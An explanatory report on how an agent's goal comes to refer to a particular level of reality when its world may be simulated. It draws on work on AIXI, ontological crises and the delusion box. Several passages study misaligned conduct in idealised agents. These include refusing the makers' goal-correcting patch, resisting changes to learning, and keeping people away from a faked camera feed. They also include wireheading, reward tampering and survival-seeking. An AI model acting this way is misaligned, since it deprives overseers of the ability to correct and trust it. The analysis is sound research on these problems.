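# Fixing in advance which level of reality an agent's goal refers to

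## Goals, simulations and levels of reality

People and machines can have goals about things outside themselves, such as diamonds, the temperature of a room or somebody's health. If an agent's surroundings turn out to be a computer simulation, such a goal could refer to more than one thing. A goal of making diamonds might refer to the simulated diamonds the agent can handle, to diamonds in the world that contains the computer, or, if that world is also simulated, to diamonds in some further world. The agent's builders can settle this in advance by including in the goal a rule that specifies which world counts. If they don't, the agent's behaviour after the discovery will depend on details of its design that nobody chose with simulations in mind. The question draws on the theory of idealised agents and on the philosophy of reference, which studies how words and thoughts come to be about particular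 things.

### What an agent maximises

The usual idealisation is the expected utility maximiser. Its goal takes the form of a utility function, a rule giving each possible outcome a number, and it picks the act with the highest expected value of that number:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), a paper on agents with randomly generated goals, the utility function of such an agent describes all of its final goals. An agent whose function gives every outcome the same number has, in effect, no goals. This suggests that we can say an agent "cares" about the diamonds in some world if its utility changes with the number of diamonds there, other things being equal.

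Much then depends on what counts as an outcome. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) uses a standard set-up in which agent and environment take turns. The agent sends out an action, and the environment returns a percept, a piece of data on the agent's input channel. A history is the list of all actions and percepts so far. The agent has a belief, which gives the probability of each possible next percept for any history and next action, and a utility function, which assigns every history a number between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later utilities less weight. A camera might send the agent pixels that diamonds caused, but the history would contain those pixels and not the diamonds themselves.

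A goal about diamonds therefore needs a world model. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes computing utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history, and then evaluates the model. Hibbard gives the example of judging his dogs reasonably happy because he believes they are resting in the kitchen, although he cannot see them. Designers of such an agent must write the goal before the agent has learned the model. They can only supply a specification, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", and rely on the agent to match it to some structure in the model it learns.

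Hibbard points out that a specification may match nothing in the learned model, or several things. He expects designers to avoid this in practice by making valid assumptions about the environment and wording their specifications flexibly. With simulations, flexible wording makes the problem of multiple matches worse, because a looser description of diamond will fit diamonds in more worlds.

Diamond is a good test case because it looks easy to define. *Ontology identification*, a LessWrong entry about agents whose picture of the world changes, uses this example and defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose an agent with this goal learns that a computer is simulating its surroundings. Its model now contains carbon atoms both in the simulation and in the world that houses the computer, and some in each place are bonded to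 four others. The definition fits both kinds, so it doesn't determine which the goal refers to. Objecting that simulated carbon is not carbon assumes an answer to what "carbon" means for an agent that has only ever encountered the simulated kind.

Hibbard also mentions that when he watches a film, what he sees updates his model of a make-believe world but not his model of the real one, and that the two models play very different roles in his motives. This separation works well for a viewer outside the film, but an agent that discovers it has been living in a simulation has to know which of the two models its goal referred to.

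### A stack of three worlds

A level is one world in a stack, where a computer in each world may be simulating the world below. The base level is the world, if there is one, that nothing else simulates. A simulation is nested if it runs on a computer inside another simulation.

The running example has three levels. World 1 is unsimulated, World 2 runs on a computer in World 1, and World 3 runs on a computer in World 2. The makers are the people who built the agent and chose its goal. They live in World 2 and may well believe that it is the base level. They run the agent in World 3, where its camera registers light and its arm moves matter. A simulator is anyone who runs a simulation that contains the agent, which includes both the makers and the people in World 1 who run World 2. The people in World 1 had no part in designing the agent and may not know that it exists.

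An anchor is a rule, written into the goal before the agent runs, that fixes which level of reality the goal refers to. One candidate ties the goal to the agent's percepts. A second ties it to the embedded level (World 3), the world whose objects the agent's sensors and actuators directly interact with. A third ties it to the makers' world (World 2), the level containing the people who built the agent and chose its goal. The table includes the base level for contrast.

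| Anchor | What counts as success for "make diamonds" | Does a World 3 warehouse full of diamonds count? |
|---|---|---|
| Percepts | The input channel carries the data that diamonds would produce | Only through what the camera sends |
| Embedded level | There are diamonds in World 3 | Yes |
| Makers' world | There are diamonds in World 2 | Only if it leads to diamonds in World 2 |
| Base level | There are diamonds in World 1 | Only if it leads to diamonds in World 1 |

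A goal defined over an agent's percepts does not refer to any world, which is part of its appeal. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, observes that the set of possible percept sequences stays the same however much the agent's model of the world changes. He still finds percept-based goals unsatisfactory, because builders care about changes in the environment and the input data are only a proxy for those changes.

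The base-level row shows that asking for "real" diamonds helps little. The makers presumably mean stones they could pick up, which are in World 2. If the agent takes "real" to mean unsimulated, its goal will refer to diamonds in a world the makers have never seen.

In ordinary engineering, the levels of reality that a goal could refer to are the same. If an agent runs in a robot in its makers' laboratory, and that laboratory is in an unsimulated world, then the level the agent is embedded in, the makers' world and the base level are one place. A designer can therefore write "diamonds" for years without having to decide which of the three the word refers to.

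*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses "embedded" differently, to describe an agent made of the same stuff as its surroundings. It contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game from outside through a screen and a controller, with Emmy, who is part of the environment she is trying to change. In this report, the embedded level depends only on the agent's sensors and actuators. If the agent's program ran directly on World 2 hardware, with its camera and arm in World 3, the agent would resemble Alexei, but its embedded level would still be World 3.

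### Why settle the level beforehand

Once an agent has a goal, it will assess any change its makers propose to that goal. This is a problem if they wait until the agent discovers that it is in a simulation before deciding which level of reality the diamonds they want belong to. They might wait because the agent may never make that discovery.

How it does so depends on its construction. Everitt and colleagues compare three designs for an agent that can rewrite its own utility function. A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment, so its best move is to install a function that returns 1 whatever happens. In their example a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface that lets it do exactly this. An "ignorant" agent scores the future by its present function but fails to foresee that a rewritten self would act differently. It is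 indifferent to rewriting itself and may do damage by accident. A "realistic" agent uses its present function and does foresee the change. If U₀ is the function it has when it decides, and h₁, h₂, h₃ are the histories as they lengthen, it ranks its options by

E[ U₀(h₁) + γU₀(h₂) + γ²U₀(h₃) + … ],

where the expectation allows for what its later selves will do with whatever goals they then have. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original function, at least along the course of events that actually unfolds. Hibbard had earlier proved a weaker result, for agents that change themselves only when the change is a strict improvement.

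Suppose the realistic agent has a utility function that counts World 3 diamonds, perhaps because those happened to match its specification. It learns about World 2, and its designers offer a patch that would make it count World 2 diamonds instead. The agent uses U₀ to compare a future in which its later self keeps filling World 3 with diamonds to one in which its later self pursues World 2 diamonds. The second is worse by U₀, so the agent declines the patch unless the designers can offer or threaten something that matters in World 3. Everitt and colleagues list this as one drawback of realistic agents, which will resist if the designers got the initial utility function wrong and want to correct it.

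The makers can postpone the decision, but only if the original goal provides for it. They could write a function that counts diamonds at whichever level they name when the agent asks, which would fix in advance who decides and how the agent is to recognise the answer. The original goal must also provide for letting the agent learn the right level, because Everitt and colleagues note that if learning alters the utility function, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. De Blanc's remedy for ontological crises, in which an agent adopts a new model where its old goal is not well defined, is also applied in advance. The programmer specifies utilities for one model, and a procedure translates them to all the others before anyone turns the agent on.

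*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes the claim that rational agents keep their goals, arguing that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby neglect a required means to any goal it has. One case in the LessWrong discussion of the paper concerns Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever somebody presents it to her. She drops the goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. On the paper's account, she has not failed at anything, because by Tuesday she no longer has the goal. A critic in the same discussion describes Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and knows that she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. The critic argues that Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knowingly chooses the act that prevents it.

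The two sides differ over which goal should score a future in which the agent's goal has changed. Everitt and colleagues define their realistic agent as always using U₀, so their theorem cannot show that every rational agent must be built that way. In the discussion, one of the paper's authors grants that AI systems will plausibly have preferences that preserve themselves, for reasons other than instrumental rationality. For makers deciding whether to wait, the dispute matters less than it might seem, because even if Southan, Ward and Semler are right and the agent could give up World 3 diamonds without being irrational, it would have no particular reason to adopt World 2 diamonds instead.

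### Position, concern and influence

It is easy to confuse which level of reality an agent is on, which level it cares about, and which levels it can affect. The level it is on is a matter of fact, and the agent has beliefs about it. What it cares about depends on its utility function, and what it can affect depends on the causal connections between worlds.

It is hard to tell from an agent's behaviour whether it disbelieves in a possibility or doesn't care about it. *ontology identification* points out that an agent behaves the same way whether it gives a class of universes zero probability or gives every outcome in them the same utility. Suppose one agent is certain its world is unsimulated, and another thinks it is probably in a simulation but assigns the same utility to every outcome in which it is. If the second agent's actions don't change the probability that it is simulated, the simulated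 cases add the same amount to the expected utility of every option, so they don't affect its choice. Both agents then act as though simulations did not exist. Fixing the first agent requires changing its prior, the probabilities it starts with before any evidence, while fixing the second requires changing its goal.

The level an agent cares about may also differ from the levels it can influence. An agent in World 3 anchored to the makers' world cares about World 2 but may have very little influence over it. The makers might read its reports and build what it designs, or they might only glance at a summary after the run ends. An agent anchored to the embedded level doesn't care about World 2 for its own sake, but it has a strong practical interest in what happens there because the people in World 2 can switch World 3 off. An agent can also influence levels below its own. It could build a computer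 in World 3 and simulate a World 4 full of diamonds, but those diamonds wouldn't count under any of the three anchors that name a world.

### Three tests for an anchor

An anchor should pick out exactly one world, however the worlds are nested. "The makers' world" does so in the running example, but it is less clear which world it picks out if people in World 1 planned the project and set up World 2 so that its inhabitants would carry it out. The embedded level has a similar weakness. Demski and Garrabrant warn that an environment much larger than the agent may contain other copies of it, which leaves the agent without well-defined input and output channels. If one copy in World 2 and another in World 3 receive the same percepts, "the world my sensors interact with" could refer to either world.

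The anchor should also work when the agent doesn't know how many levels there are. The agent in World 3 would receive the same percepts if World 1 were itself a simulation, or if there were fifty worlds above it. The simulation argument, in which the chance of being in a simulation depends on how many simulations civilisations might run, is a reason to take such possibilities seriously. An agent can pursue diamonds at its embedded level without knowing the number of levels. If its goal instead concerns diamonds at the base level, each hypothesis about the number of levels places them in a different world, and if the levels continue upward without end, there is no base level for the goal to refer to.

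It also matters whether someone other than the agent can change which level of reality its goal refers to. The theorem about realistic agents doesn't rule this out, because Everitt and colleagues consider only changes that the agent makes to its own utility function. An outsider might also change what the goal refers to without altering the function. Suppose the function refers to diamonds in whatever world is the most probable cause of the agent's percepts. *Ontology identification* describes a manoeuvre called Christiano's hack, after the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which distant superintelligences predictably decide to simulate many agents that cannot tell themselves apart from the original. If the original is advanced enough to work out that they would do this, its best guess about the cause of its percepts shifts to their simulations, and its goal then refers to diamonds in a world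 that the superintelligences chose.

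## What happens when nobody chooses the level

If nobody fixes which level of reality an agent's goal refers to, the agent still has to act when it finds evidence that it is in a simulation, and its utility function still assigns values to outcomes in some world. In the two cases below, one agent's goal comes to refer to diamonds in an outer world that may not exist, while the other's usually keeps referring to the world the agent can observe and act on.

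### AIXI and its hypotheses

The first case modifies AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI begins without knowing how its environment works, so it considers every computable set of dynamics and rewards as a hypothesis, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains. Each hypothesis ν is a program that takes in the agent's actions and puts out predicted percepts. Its prior weight is

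w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)),

where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that does the job, so one extra bit halves the weight. After each percept, AIXI multiplies a hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that percept. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward across the whole weighted collection. No real computer could run AIXI, but it shows what an agent would do if computing power were no obstacle.

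AIXI's hypotheses only need to predict percepts, and they can do so by any method. *Ontology identification problem*, an Arbital article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives an extreme example. A program might predict well by simulating a large universe, finding a superintelligent civilisation in it and giving that civilisation a reason to forecast AIXI's next percept. To count diamonds, a utility function would have to decode the simulated universe, locate the civilisation and find its concept of diamond. Even then, the count would be available only if the civilisation had already worked out how much diamond there was in AIXI's surroundings. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to a much wider class of utility functions, but these still assign values to histories of actions and percepts, whereas a diamond maximiser needs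 hypotheses in which its utility function can find the diamonds.

### A diamond maximiser that knows only atoms

Yudkowsky imagines programmers who know about atoms but not about nuclei or quantum mechanics. In their agent's models, each carbon atom is a type-6 object with a list of the atoms it bonds with. The utility function counts the type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four other type-6 objects. So that the function always has such objects to count, the programmers replace AIXI's hypotheses with simulated universes of classical atoms. Yudkowsky calls this agent AIXI-atomic.

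Classical physics fails to explain some everyday phenomena, so the simulation rules include ad hoc adjustments that reproduce everything the programmers have observed. In every hypothesis, the agent uses the same fixed rule to turn the simulated light that strikes its webcam into a predicted percept. The real universe in this setup is like ours except that it contains one impermeable computer, powerful enough to run the agent.

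Then the agent meets evidence for quantum mechanics, and its beliefs change as follows.

1. Experiments give results that the simulation rules don't predict. Atomic universes that behave as the programmers expected lose most of their weight.
2. The agent cannot shift this weight to a quantum universe, because none of its hypotheses is one. Updating multiplies a prior probability by a likelihood, and a prior of zero stays at zero.
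3. Some atomic universes still fit the results. In some of them, atoms happen to have moved in ways that mimic quantum effects in every experiment so far. In others, atoms form an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam.
4. A list of coincidences gets longer with every experiment, whereas the description of the computer need only include the quantum laws once. Suppose, to invent some figures, that the coincidences cost 20 bits per experiment and the computer costs 10,000 bits in total. The two explanations tie after 500 experiments. After 600, the computer is ahead by a factor of 2^2000.
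5. The agent applies its utility function to the winning hypothesis. It finds type-6 objects in the computer and in the world around it. It finds none in the simulated quantum universe, because the carbon there consists of patterns in the computer's memory. The agent's goal now concerns diamonds in the outer world.

The computer would have to be huge. Perrier (2025), in *Quantum AIXI*, notes that simulating quantum systems classically carries an exponential overhead. Storing the full state of 300 two-state particles would take 2^300 numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. AIXI's prior penalises long descriptions, not large machines, so the computer's size hardly counts against the hypothesis. Yudkowsky's variant does limit how long each simulated universe may run, so the computer qualifies only if that limit is generous.

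If our universe is the base level, AIXI-atomic ends up pursuing diamonds one level above it, where no world exists. In the three-world stack, if the agent is in World 3 and all three worlds obey quantum mechanics, it will ignore the diamonds in each of them and imagine an atomic world that contains all three. It will pursue the makers' diamonds only if World 2 happens to consist of classical atoms.

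World 3 might instead be a perfect simulation of classical atoms, in which case the agent will fill it with diamonds. But if the makers then send the agent convincing evidence that a computer is running World 3, its best hypothesis becomes an atomic world with that computer in it. Under this hypothesis, the diamonds it has already made are patterns in the computer's memory, so they no longer count.

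Yudkowsky says it isn't obvious how AIXI-atomic would behave once its goal had moved outwards. It would have no reason to make diamonds nearby unless doing so affected the outer world. In an online discussion of agents whose models change, Paul Christiano thought it very unlikely that an agent that could barely influence what it valued would do nothing. He thought it would more likely gather resources to find out whether it could have an influence, or act for the sake of improbable worlds where influence was easier.

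### Believing only in atoms, or caring only about them

Letting the agent believe in quantum universes won't fix the problem if its utility function stays the same. The agent will be indifferent to everything in those universes, so it will make the same choices as if it didn't believe in them.

Let A be the set of atomic universes and Q the set of quantum ones. The repaired agent gives both a positive probability, and the repair leaves the relative probabilities of the atomic universes as they were. When the utility function looks for type-6 objects in a quantum universe, it finds none and returns 0. The expected utility of a plan a is therefore

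EU(a) = P(A) × E[diamonds | A, a] + P(Q) × 0.

The original agent ranks plans by E[diamonds | A, a] alone. Since P(A) is a positive number that is the same for every plan, the two agents rank all plans in the same order, however small P(A) becomes. If evidence reduces P(A) to one in a billion, a plan that would make 5 million diamonds in the atomic universes still beats one that would make 3 million, although the difference in expected utility is only 0.002.

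The repaired agent would be almost certain that it lived in a quantum universe, but would act as if it didn't. To change this behaviour, the programmers would have to specify what the utility function should count in a quantum universe.

In the same discussion, Christiano argued more generally that if designers write an agent's prior and utility function in one ontology, the agent can never abandon that ontology. It will either grow more and more confused or, if its prior is expressive enough, model its observations inside the original ontology, as AIXI-atomic does with its giant computer. The utility function still applies unchanged, but it may no longer correspond to reality as its designers intended.

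More evidence would not help the agent, because it interprets everything it learns using the same prior. Even AIXI, which considers every computable hypothesis, has a milder form of this weakness. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reviews results showing that a badly chosen universal prior can stop AIXI from ever converging on the best actions.

### Translating a goal into a new ontology

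An agent that does switch to a new ontology has a different problem, called an ontological crisis. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* gives the human example of a believer who loses faith in God and finds that old motives no longer make sense. De Blanc's example is an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model, it may find no atoms in the model.

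Intuitively, an agent in this position should reinterpret its terms. AIXI-atomic, for instance, should conclude that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and reports that nobody has a candidate formula for it, but de Blanc's paper gives one for a narrow class of models.

These models have a finite number of hidden states. A matrix Tˣ holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another when the agent takes action x, and a matrix A holds the probabilities of each state producing each percept. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

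The translation runs from new states to old. A map φ gives each new state s a probability distribution over old states t, and the new utility function is

U₁(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U₀(t), summed over all old states t.

A new state thus gets the average utility of the old states it corresponds to. To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a map in the other direction, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it may not be a true inverse. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict an action's effect there and translate the result back, he wants us to get roughly what the new model predicts. He wants the same to hold in reverse, and corresponding states to produce similar percepts.

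He measures the mismatch between two probability distributions by their Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P ‖ R) = Σ P(i) × log(P(i) / R(i)).

This is zero when the distributions are the same. It is infinite if R gives zero probability to something that P treats as possible. Applied to matrices, D adds up the divergences of their columns. The best pair of maps makes this total as small as possible:

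Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

(The percept terms here follow de Blanc's description in words, because the matrices in his printed versions have incompatible dimensions.)

He tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and its sensor shows whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran a simple hill-climbing search ten times from random starting values, and the best map was:

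| Cell in the new model | Corresponding cell in the old model | New utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent goes to the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc remarks that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the initial information. This is true of the two ends, but in his figures the middle cell of the five maps back to itself only 28% of the time. This loss doesn't affect a goal about the end of the corridor, but it would affect a goal of standing in the old cell 2, because the new cell 3 would then be worth about half as much as the new cell 2.

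Colthurst (2013) objects that the translated function may not be what the agent wants. He imagines a line that turns out to have 100 positions instead of 10, with utility rising towards one end. If each old position corresponds to a block of ten new ones, utility rises in steps, and the agent has no reason to move within a block. A reader replied that φ can spread a new state's probability over several old states, which would smooth out the steps. This answers the example, although de Blanc's criterion doesn't require smoothness. Colthurst would add preferences about how to extend preferences, for instance in favour of smooth or simple utility functions.

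The forum user jimrandomh (2011) invited comments on de Blanc's paper in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*. One reader complained that de Blanc never explained why he used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which changes when its two arguments swap places. Another thought any specific algorithm was premature while so many philosophical problems remained. De Blanc himself had called the method ad hoc and computationally intractable for large ontologies.

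### A corridor inside a computer

Resemblance alone doesn't always determine what a goal should cover. In Arbital's example, carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and whether it counts towards diamond depends partly on what one values. Simulated carbon is a more extreme case, because it may behave like carbon in every way that anyone in the simulation can check. De Blanc's method would compare behaviour to settle the matter, so it should be possible to work out which level it would select.

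Suppose the four-cell corridor is in World 3, and the agent learns that a computer in World 2 is running it. A physical corridor next to the computer also has four cells and contains a trolley. The new model has 16 states, each a pair (c, r), where c is the agent's cell according to the computer's memory and r is the trolley's cell. The agent's actions change only c, and its sensor depends only on c. Its old goal of being at the right end could now mean c = 4, or it could mean r = 4.

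A map that translates by c predicts the right percept in all 16 states, while one that translates by r predicts the wrong percept in 10 of them. For example, if the agent is at the left end and the trolley is at the right, the new model assigns probability 1 to the sensor showing the left end, but the translated old model assigns it probability 0, so the penalty is infinite. The dynamics also favor c, because translating by r implies that the trolley will roll when the agent steps, and it doesn't.

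Translating by c also incurs a penalty, because the old model does not represent the trolley. If the return map assigns the trolley's position at random, the penalty is log 4 for each state and action, or about 44 in total using natural logarithms. This is finite, so the method selects c over r. In this example, it therefore selects the embedded level, the one that drives the agent's sensors and responds to its movements.

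Colthurst would probably reach the same answer with little searching for a map, because he thinks that evidence for a new ontology usually suggests the map as well. Detailed evidence that a computer is running World 3 would include some account of how its memory encodes World 3. That account is already a map from the computer's states to the states of the simulated corridor.

In some cases, however, the method doesn't prefer the embedded level, and one of these involves diamonds. Suppose the old model includes a sealed vault that may contain diamonds, and the agent can't see inside it or change its contents. The new model has a simulated vault in World 3 and a physical one in World 2, both sealed. Swapping the two vaults leaves every transition and percept probability unchanged, so a map that ties the goal to one vault scores the same as a map that ties it to the other. De Blanc requires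 that labels make no difference, so calling one of the vaults simulated won't break the tie. The result would depend on where the search started. If the agent could put diamonds into the World 3 vault or look inside it, the method would favour World 3 again.

There is a further gap if sensors are unreliable. Suppose the sensor shows the correct reading 98% of the time and each of the two wrong readings 1% of the time. Mistaking one end of the corridor for the other then adds about 4.4 per state to the mismatch, which a better match elsewhere could offset. This might happen if the agent's old model described physics in full detail, but World 3 turned out to be a simulation that computes the inside of a stone only when somebody cuts it open. Matter in World 2 might then follow the old model's physics more closely than matter in World 3 does. World 2 would still match badly wherever the agent's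 arm can reach, but the better match could outweigh this because most of the world is out of reach.

The percepts would then favour World 3, and much of the physics would favour World 2. De Blanc's total includes a transition term for every action the agent can take, but the number of percept terms is fixed, so a longer list of actions gives the physics more weight. An engineer who gave the arm a few more positions could move the goal from World 3 to World 2 without changing the definition of diamond.

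## Goals defined over the agent's own inputs

De Blanc's method can move a goal to the wrong world because it has to match things in one model with things in another. A goal about percepts needs no matching, because its utility function depends only on the data received through the input channel, whatever the agent believes about their source. De Blanc describes this as a way to avoid ontological crises. AIXI already works this way, and he thinks humans and other animals partly do too.

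### A goal that never needs translating

Suppose an agent considers several hypotheses ν, each with a weight w(ν), and its utility depends only on the history h. The expected utility of a plan a is

EU(a) = Σ w(ν) × P(h | ν, a) × U(h), summed over all hypotheses ν and histories h.

Suppose World 3 is unsimulated under one hypothesis and runs on a computer in World 2 under another. If both hypotheses give every history the same probability under every plan, shifting weight between them won't change any plan's expected utility, so the agent could be wrong about the number of levels and still choose the same plan. An agent that wanted diamonds in its makers' world, by contrast, would have to work out which world was theirs.

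An agent's set of possible inputs stays fixed only as long as its hardware does. De Blanc assumes that the agent's sensors and motors never change, and he leaves open what to do when someone replaces them. If engineers swap a black-and-white camera for a colour one, a goal defined over the old pixels will still need translating.

Designers also have to decide what a record that stops is worth, since somebody may switch the simulation off. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which the agent chooses between two actions at every step. Action 1 is safe and brings a reward of 1. Action 2 brings a reward of 2, but half the time the percepts end instead. A reward at step t has weight 2^(−t). If an ended record earns nothing more, always choosing action 1 is worth 1, while always choosing action 2 is worth

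2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3,

so the agent plays safe. But a predictor can also ignore hypotheses that have stopped making predictions and rescale the rest, which Wyeth and Hutter describe as the most common proposal. On that rule action 2 is worth 2, and the agent takes the risk. They also mention that an agent whose rewards are all negative may become suicidal if it treats the end of the record as a permanent reward of zero.

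### Algorithmic idealism

A percept goal makes an agent's location irrelevant to what it values. In *Algorithmic idealism*, the physicist Müller (2025) proposes that location is also irrelevant to what an agent should expect. Müller takes "what will I experience next?" as the basic question of physics and treats the external world as an approximation that emerges from the answers.

He describes an agent at a given moment by its self state, an abstract pattern. For a human, this might be the pattern of connections in the brain. The chance that an agent in state x will next be in state y is whatever a universal method of induction would predict from x, regardless of where the pattern occurs. If an ordinary brain and several simulations all contain the same pattern, the agent should think of itself as the whole class of them, and there is no answer to which one it "really" is.

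This leads Müller to reject the simulation argument's premise that you are probably simulated if simulated beings greatly outnumber unsimulated ones. He argues that the number of copies is irrelevant, because induction extends the regularities in an agent's past. The agent should therefore expect ordinary life to continue, not the Moon to turn into the face of a creature who says it made the world. In his view, "I am in base reality" and "I am in a perfect simulation of base reality" are also both category mistakes, since the agent is a pattern and is not fundamentally in any world.

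He does allow one practical difference. The inhabitants of a simulation that runs without outside intervention can equally well treat it as a free-standing world, but if information enters from the world above, they have reason to include that world in their picture of reality.

Müller's account of interventions in a simulation is stranger. Suppose an operator watching a simulated person, Charlie, puts a giant pink rabbit next to her house. The operator will see the figure on the screen react with surprise. But the probabilities of Charlie's next experiences depend only on her self state, which the operator left alone, so she will probably go on experiencing a world without the rabbit. Müller calls the figure on the screen a probabilistic changeling, meaning that it now represents a much less likely agent than the Charlie the operator knew. He argues similarly that switching off an isolated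 simulation leaves its inhabitants essentially unaffected. An agent that accepted this would presumably see no danger in Wyeth and Hutter's action 2 if the percepts ended only because someone switched off the simulation.

If Müller is right, there is no fact about which level an agent in an isolated simulation is on, so the agent can't be wrong about it. That would strongly support percept goals, but his theory is unfinished. In *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), a later version that answers common questions, he explains that the theory's simplest mathematical form assumes that self states grow one bit at a time and never lose information. He is still looking for a form without this assumption. He also grants that outsiders can't check the theory's predictions about private experience, and rests his case on its agreement with physics where they can check it. The theory is also about expectation,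 so makers who want diamonds could accept all of it and still be disappointed by an agent that only looks at pictures of diamonds.

### The delusion box

An agent that values percepts may find it easier to change its percepts than to change the world. Researchers call this wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes wireheading from other kinds of reward hacking, in which the measuring equipment works as intended but measures the wrong thing.

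Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), study the problem by dividing the world into an inner environment and a delusion box. Observations from the inner environment pass through the box before reaching the agent. At each step, the agent outputs an ordinary action and a program that the box applies to observations. The program can turn any observation into any other, but the box initially passes everything through unchanged. They compare four agents that differ in their utility functions and in how they weight the future.

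| Agent | What gives it utility | Does it keep using the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward number in each observation | Yes, to set the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy a goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to produce those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to produce a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can | No |

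For the reinforcement-learning agent, let p be the probability it gives to the existence of the box, and r the average reward it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Using the box is worth at least p. Leaving it alone is worth at most p × r + (1 − p), since the agent can't do better than full reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

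p > 1 / (2 − r).

If the agent already expects a reward r of 0.5, it needs to be about 67% sure that the box exists. If r is 0.9, it needs to be about 91% sure.

An agent that wants to see a diamond is a goal-seeking agent, and it will use the box at a much smaller p. In Ring and Orseau's set-up, the value of reaching the goal halves with every step of delay. Suppose that mining a diamond and holding it up to the camera takes ten steps, and that the box can produce the same picture in one. Mining is then worth at most 2^(−10) and the box at least p/2, so the agent will use the box if p is above 1/512.

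In practice, the box could be a picture taped over the lens or a new cable into the back of the camera. The reinforcement-learning agent can alter its reward number and leave the rest of the observation alone, so it still knows what is going on around it. The diamond-watcher has to replace the camera's image, which blinds it. It also has a reason to keep people away from the camera, because they might remove the fake image.

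*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a small grid world in which an agent can earn reward by altering its own inputs. The agent sees four squares and earns reward for each diamond it sees in a goal area. It can visit a special square that adds a fake diamond to its view, which stays there as it moves, like a sticker on a lens. It gets the most reward by covering all four squares with stickers and then walking to the goal area. The paper notes that a picture in front of a camera doesn't break the camera, which still shows whatever is in front of it. To call the agent's behavior tampering, we have to say that the task was about real diamonds, which a goal defined over percepts leaves out.

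They also show that the percept goal can do more than the example suggests, because a utility function can depend on the whole history of actions and observations, not just the latest picture. If a fixed way of acting reliably achieves the task, a designer can reward the agent only for histories in which it has acted that way. In the grid world, the agent would have to go up one square, then right, and then stop. This removes the incentive to use stickers, but a designer who knew the right actions could simply program them in.

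Using the inputs as evidence of something else doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an agent that receives a large reward when the world is as its makers want it, and has to work out what pleased them. It may conclude that they were pleased by the sending of the reward. No observation can refute this, because the reward always arrives with whatever it was meant to indicate.

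Ring and Orseau study idealised agents and present their conclusions as informal arguments, not theorems. Others have built small working versions of the problem. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, includes a grid with one tile that lets the agent rewrite its sensors so that every percept carries a reward of about 10^16. In the experiments in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents learned from an internal signal for the relief of their needs. The signal's total was provably capped, but the agents still fed themselves the signal and left both tasks unsolved. Solving the tasks was optimal at every setting checked, so these agents were making a mistake by their own measure, whereas Ring and Orseau's agents use the box because it is their best option.

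The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box because it learns nothing new about the inner environment from output that it programmed itself. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds the condition that the box can't generate random observations. This suggests that even this agent might use a box with a source of true randomness. Makers who want diamonds cannot get them by building a knowledge-seeking agent, because it pursues knowledge instead.

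### Simulators and the input channel

In the three-world example, the agent's input channel is part of a program on the makers' computer, so the makers can write anything to it. They can't change what a percept goal refers to, but they completely control whether the agent achieves it. One remedy for wireheading is to build agents that can't control their own reward signals, but if such an agent is in a simulation, the simulators can still control those signals.

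If the agent has already found a way to feed itself perfect pictures of diamonds in World 3, simulators can't bribe it with better ones, but they can still cut off its supply. Ring and Orseau examine this situation in the second half of their paper, where they let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the reinforcement-learning agent gets full reward from the box as long as its code is intact, and none if the environment replaces that code with a program that does nothing useful. Its best policy is then the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive.

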